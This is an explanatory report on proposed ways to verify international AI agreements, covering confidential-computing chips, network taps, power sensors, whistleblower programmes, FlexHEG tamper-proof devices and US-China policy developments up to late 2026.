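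Confidential Computing, a feature of some existing AI chips, could let one country test another's AI model without either side revealing its secrets. Suppose American inspectors want to know whether a Chinese model helps with biological weapons. China does not want to reveal the model's weights, and the inspectors do not want to reveal their questions. Both sides agree on a program and send it their encrypted data. The chip runs the program and releases only a signed result, such as "pass" or "fail".

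Neither feature can detect a hidden cluster. To address this gap, the authors suggest chips that block work that breaks the rules, perhaps by combining certificates with offline licensing. Inspectors would still have to find factories and older chips that lacked this restriction.

Inspectors would get their most detailed view from the chips, because with every other method they would have to infer the computing work from outside. But they would have to trust chips that the inspected country owned and might have designed. Such hardware has a poor security record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's comparable security technologies.

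Manufacturers usually cannot fix a flaw in the silicon after making a chip. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They therefore also consider separate monitoring devices, which both sides could design for security without redesigning the AI chips.

### Network taps

A network tap is a device that copies data as it passes between computers. A tap installed in an AI cluster would record a random sample of what the chips sent one another, including some of their instructions. Inspectors would compare the sample with the owner's declaration. They would find a discrepancy if, for example, the owner claimed to be running a finished model for customers but the sample contained exchanges typical of training.

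How much inspectors learn depends on where they put the taps. Tapping the links between individual chips would reveal the most, but these links carry terabytes per second and are often proprietary or sealed in the same package as the chip. Links between servers are easier to reach and carry around 100 gigabytes per second. At that rate, one tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it would have to keep only a sample or analyse the data immediately.

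Nobody has a reliable way to analyze such recordings and show that a cluster ran only the declared program.

### Power sensors and repeated calculations

The other monitoring devices are analog sensors, which measure physical quantities such as power use and temperature. Inspectors would use the readings to estimate how much computing a cluster had done and check whether the declared work accounted for nearly all of it.

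For example, 10,000 H100s running for 30 days supply 7.2 million chip-hours. If the owner declares a training run of 10^25 operations, and the inspectors assume the chips ran at 40% of full speed, the run would account for about 7 million of them. But if the chips actually ran at 50%, the run took only 5.6 million. The owner would have 1.6 million chip-hours left for secret work, equivalent to running about 2,200 chips for the same 30 days.

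Inspectors could avoid this by assuming a higher speed, but then an honest owner with slower software could not account for all its chips. The error matters because the share of a chip's capacity actually used ranges from below 1% to around 90%. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could reduce the error by modelling each type of work and by helping owners run their chips efficiently.

Sensors cannot show that the declared work is genuine, so inspectors would also repeat parts of it. They would pick random segments of a training run, rerun each one from the model saved at its start, and check that the result roughly matched the model saved at its end. If the owner had faked 10% of the segments in a way that this test could detect, repeating 30 random segments would have about a 96% chance of exposing the fraud.

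A developer might invent records that pass the test. One defence is to require it to start from random weights and use the training data in a random order, so that it cannot choose either one to produce a particular result. The order cannot be fixed in advance when the model generates its own training data as it learns, as in some reinforcement learning.

Neither taps nor sensors can detect a data centre that inspectors do not know about. The paper proposes closing this gap by tracking random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, or by putting servers in tamper-proof cases that lock if the owner breaks the rules.

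### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

Three further layers rely on secrets being hard to keep when many people know them. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta listed 529 for Llama 3, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. These lists probably leave out many others who could notice a violation, such as suppliers and the staff who build and maintain data centres.

A formal whistleblower programme would give employees a safe way to report. The paper proposes that they regularly visit a building that the inspectors have secured, because a government could watch their computers and phones. Everyone would stay for the same length of time so that a whistleblower would not stand out. Employees could read what their employer had declared about the work they do and say whether it was true. Rewards and offers of asylum might encourage them to report.

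To catch people who do not intend to reveal anything, inspectors would interview different employees about the same work and look for contradictions. Both governments would agree on the permitted subjects in advance to protect trade secrets.

National intelligence agencies could also look for violations, using informants, intercepted messages and hacking. This is the only one of the six layers that does not need the inspected country's cooperation. Smaller countries might rely on the United States and China to watch each other, since each would want to expose the other's cheating. But other countries would find it hard to check an accusation based on secret evidence.

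These three layers need little new technology, so governments could start using them fairly quickly, but their reliability is unknown. A small, loyal and closely watched team might keep a secret despite all three, and AI could reduce the number of engineers who need to know it.

### Why the layers should be independent

Baker and colleagues designed each layer so that a full version could check all four claims without the others. Suppose each layer misses a violation half the time. If the layers fail independently, the chance that all six miss it is:

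0.5^6 = 0.0156, or about 1.6%

Many more violations can escape if the layers share a weakness. If one trick defeats all six layers in 10% of cases, and each layer misses half of all violations overall, about 11% of violations escape. The 50% figure is illustrative, since the paper gives no failure rate for any layer.

Some verification layers could share weaknesses. Inspectors might analyse the data from taps and sensors on the same computers, so an attacker who compromised those computers could defeat both layers. A team loyal enough to produce no whistleblowers would probably also hide violations from interviewers. One layer can also obstruct another. Confidential Computing may encrypt the data that chips exchange, which a tap cannot read without the key.

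People can also strengthen the technical layers, because a government would need help from engineers to hide a flaw in a chip, and those engineers might talk. One person with manufacturing experience said that a change to an existing design normally needs several approvals and that many employees would know about it.

### Unsolved problems, time and cost

The paper describes a plausible answer to every method of cheating that its authors identified. This is encouraging, but the authors were judging designs on paper, with help from 18 expert interviews. They expect that cheats could get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress on these problems:

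- **Chips:** recognise a model, its code and its data even when the owner disguises them; check that a finished chip matches its published design; develop secure, open designs for the protective features; and persuade manufacturers to adopt them.
- **Network taps:** build suitable taps, work out from their recordings what a cluster did, and set up small computing clusters that both sides can guard.
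- **Sensors:** detect fake training records, predict how fast a given job should run and how much power it should use, and build the sensors and tamper-proof cases.

As of early 2025, little or no work was under way on most of these problems. The paper gives no date by which the technical layers might be ready. It recommends building prototypes and running pilots, then asking the best available security experts to attack them, and only then mass-producing them.

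There is no total budget for verification. Precise monitoring might take one device for every data-centre chip, or millions in total, though one per server rack would be enough if inspectors accepted larger errors. Storing customers' prompts for later checks would add only about 0.01% to the cost of running a large model.

The paper reports $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of devices, and an expected $2 million to $10 million more for hardware mechanisms in general. The $4.1 million would buy about 137 H100 chips. At that level of funding, progress would probably be slow.

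### Safeguards against abuse

A system that can inspect every large AI project could help a government steal secrets or control its competitors. Baker and colleagues would limit inspections to large-scale work and release as little information as possible, ideally only whether a project complies. Both sides would examine the designs of the monitoring devices, take apart a random sample, and restrict what the devices could transmit.

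The paper is more cautious about devices that can stop a chip from working. It says several parties should have to approve a shutdown. Alternatively, the system could tell inspectors about each licence without letting them refuse it. The paper also recommends against developing better lie detectors for interviews, because governments could easily misuse them.

Human inspectors may learn secrets they cannot forget. AI agents might do some of the detailed checking instead, since their operators can erase their memory afterwards. In 2025 the authors did not know when such agents would be reliable enough.

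These safeguards protect the inspected country better than they protect everyone else. If the two largest AI powers controlled the approvals, they could agree to use the system against smaller countries or new competitors. A third-party inspectorate would reduce this risk, but according to the paper, it would take longer to set up and would lack the intelligence services of a major state.

### The O'Gara and Kulp paper and FlexHEG

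Kulp also contributed to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, a May 2025 paper whose lead authors also included Aidan O'Gara of Oxford University. Kulp was a fellow at RAND, but a footnote states that Kulp's views in the paper are not RAND's, so it is not a RAND publication. The paper covers four uses of chip features: reporting on training and finished models, confirming how chips are connected, verifying location, and offline licensing.

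O'Gara, Kulp and their co-authors connect these uses to export controls more directly than the RAND paper does. If the United States could tell where chips were, it might not have to extend its controls to every country that smugglers pass through. They also write of rules "agreed by democratic nations", which could work among American allies, but China is unlikely to accept inspections under rules it had no part in writing.

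*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious design, known as FlexHEG, in which each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof case with a separate "guarantee processor". All data going in or out would pass through this processor, which could confirm, for example, that a model was trained with less than a certain amount of compute, without revealing the exact figure. If someone opened the case, the device would erase its keys and could permanently disable the AI chip.

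Baker and colleagues treat the FlexHEG as a kind of network tap that can also enforce rules. A group of states could change those rules through software updates, and a chip might stop working if it went three months without one. The updates would make the system adaptable, but whoever controlled them would have great power over every country that used the chips.

Rival states would need a reason to trust the device. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that two blocs could each make one of the device's two guarantee processors, and that the device would lock if their outputs differed. They also propose testing one in every 1,000 finished devices. If a factory slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, there would be a 63% chance of selecting at least one for testing. For 5,000 compromised devices, the chance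 would be over 99%, although the testers would still have to recognise the flaw.

### What engineers had built by late 2026

The most developed pieces come from ordinary commercial security. Nvidia and others have built versions of Confidential Computing, and the UK government's AI Security Institute used it in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. The pilot is evidence that two organisations can run a test without sharing all their secrets. But the participants were cooperating, so it does not show that the chips would withstand a hostile state.

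*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026), a survey of 20 mechanisms, found that the easiest ones to introduce mostly monitor chips or support administrative enforcement. The mechanisms a treaty would need most, including meters inside chips and proof of how a developer trained a model, still required research and development, as did FlexHEGs.

In June 2026, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* set out a schematic design for a gateway that would capture a cluster's traffic for later checks. The design adds detail to the network tap that Baker and colleagues had described, but it is still an early step.

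Oxford researchers were more optimistic about existing technology. *Verification for International AI Governance*, published in the same month as the RAND paper, found that states could verify some agreements with hardware they already had, and others after major investment. The two papers are compatible if the agreements that existing hardware can verify are narrow. Confirming that a developer ran a particular test, for instance, is much easier than proving that a country has no secret training runs.

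*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) argues that governments could use export checks to test mechanisms for later agreements. Nvidia's location software could show how often such checks fail or raise false alarms. It would be a poor test of whether China could trust the checks, because an American company runs the system.

### Whether governments have taken up the idea

No government appears to have adopted hardware verification for an international agreement on AI. Britain has done the most to support the research, through the pilot and its research funder ARIA, which commissioned the FlexHEG reports. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a full draft treaty, written by researchers rather than diplomats, that would require countries to switch off chips that inspectors could not verify.

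In September 2026, the United States and China announced a formal dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which commit them to exchange views and communicate but do not require inspections.

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such testing is one of the rules that Baker and colleagues had in mind, but countries can exchange advice without proving that they follow it. Verification would matter if the governments made the advice binding. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

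At their meeting in Shenzhen later in November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. It is unclear whether officials have privately discussed using chips or monitoring devices to verify compliance.

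The RAND paper's methods would do little to verify that promise. Inspectors can use them to check what a large data centre did over several months, but a weapon can run a small model on its own chip. Inspectors would also need to know whether a person had approved a particular strike. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), the Oxford researchers expected severe political obstacles to detailed rules on AI in weapons. An agreement about training or testing large civilian models would suit the hardware much better.
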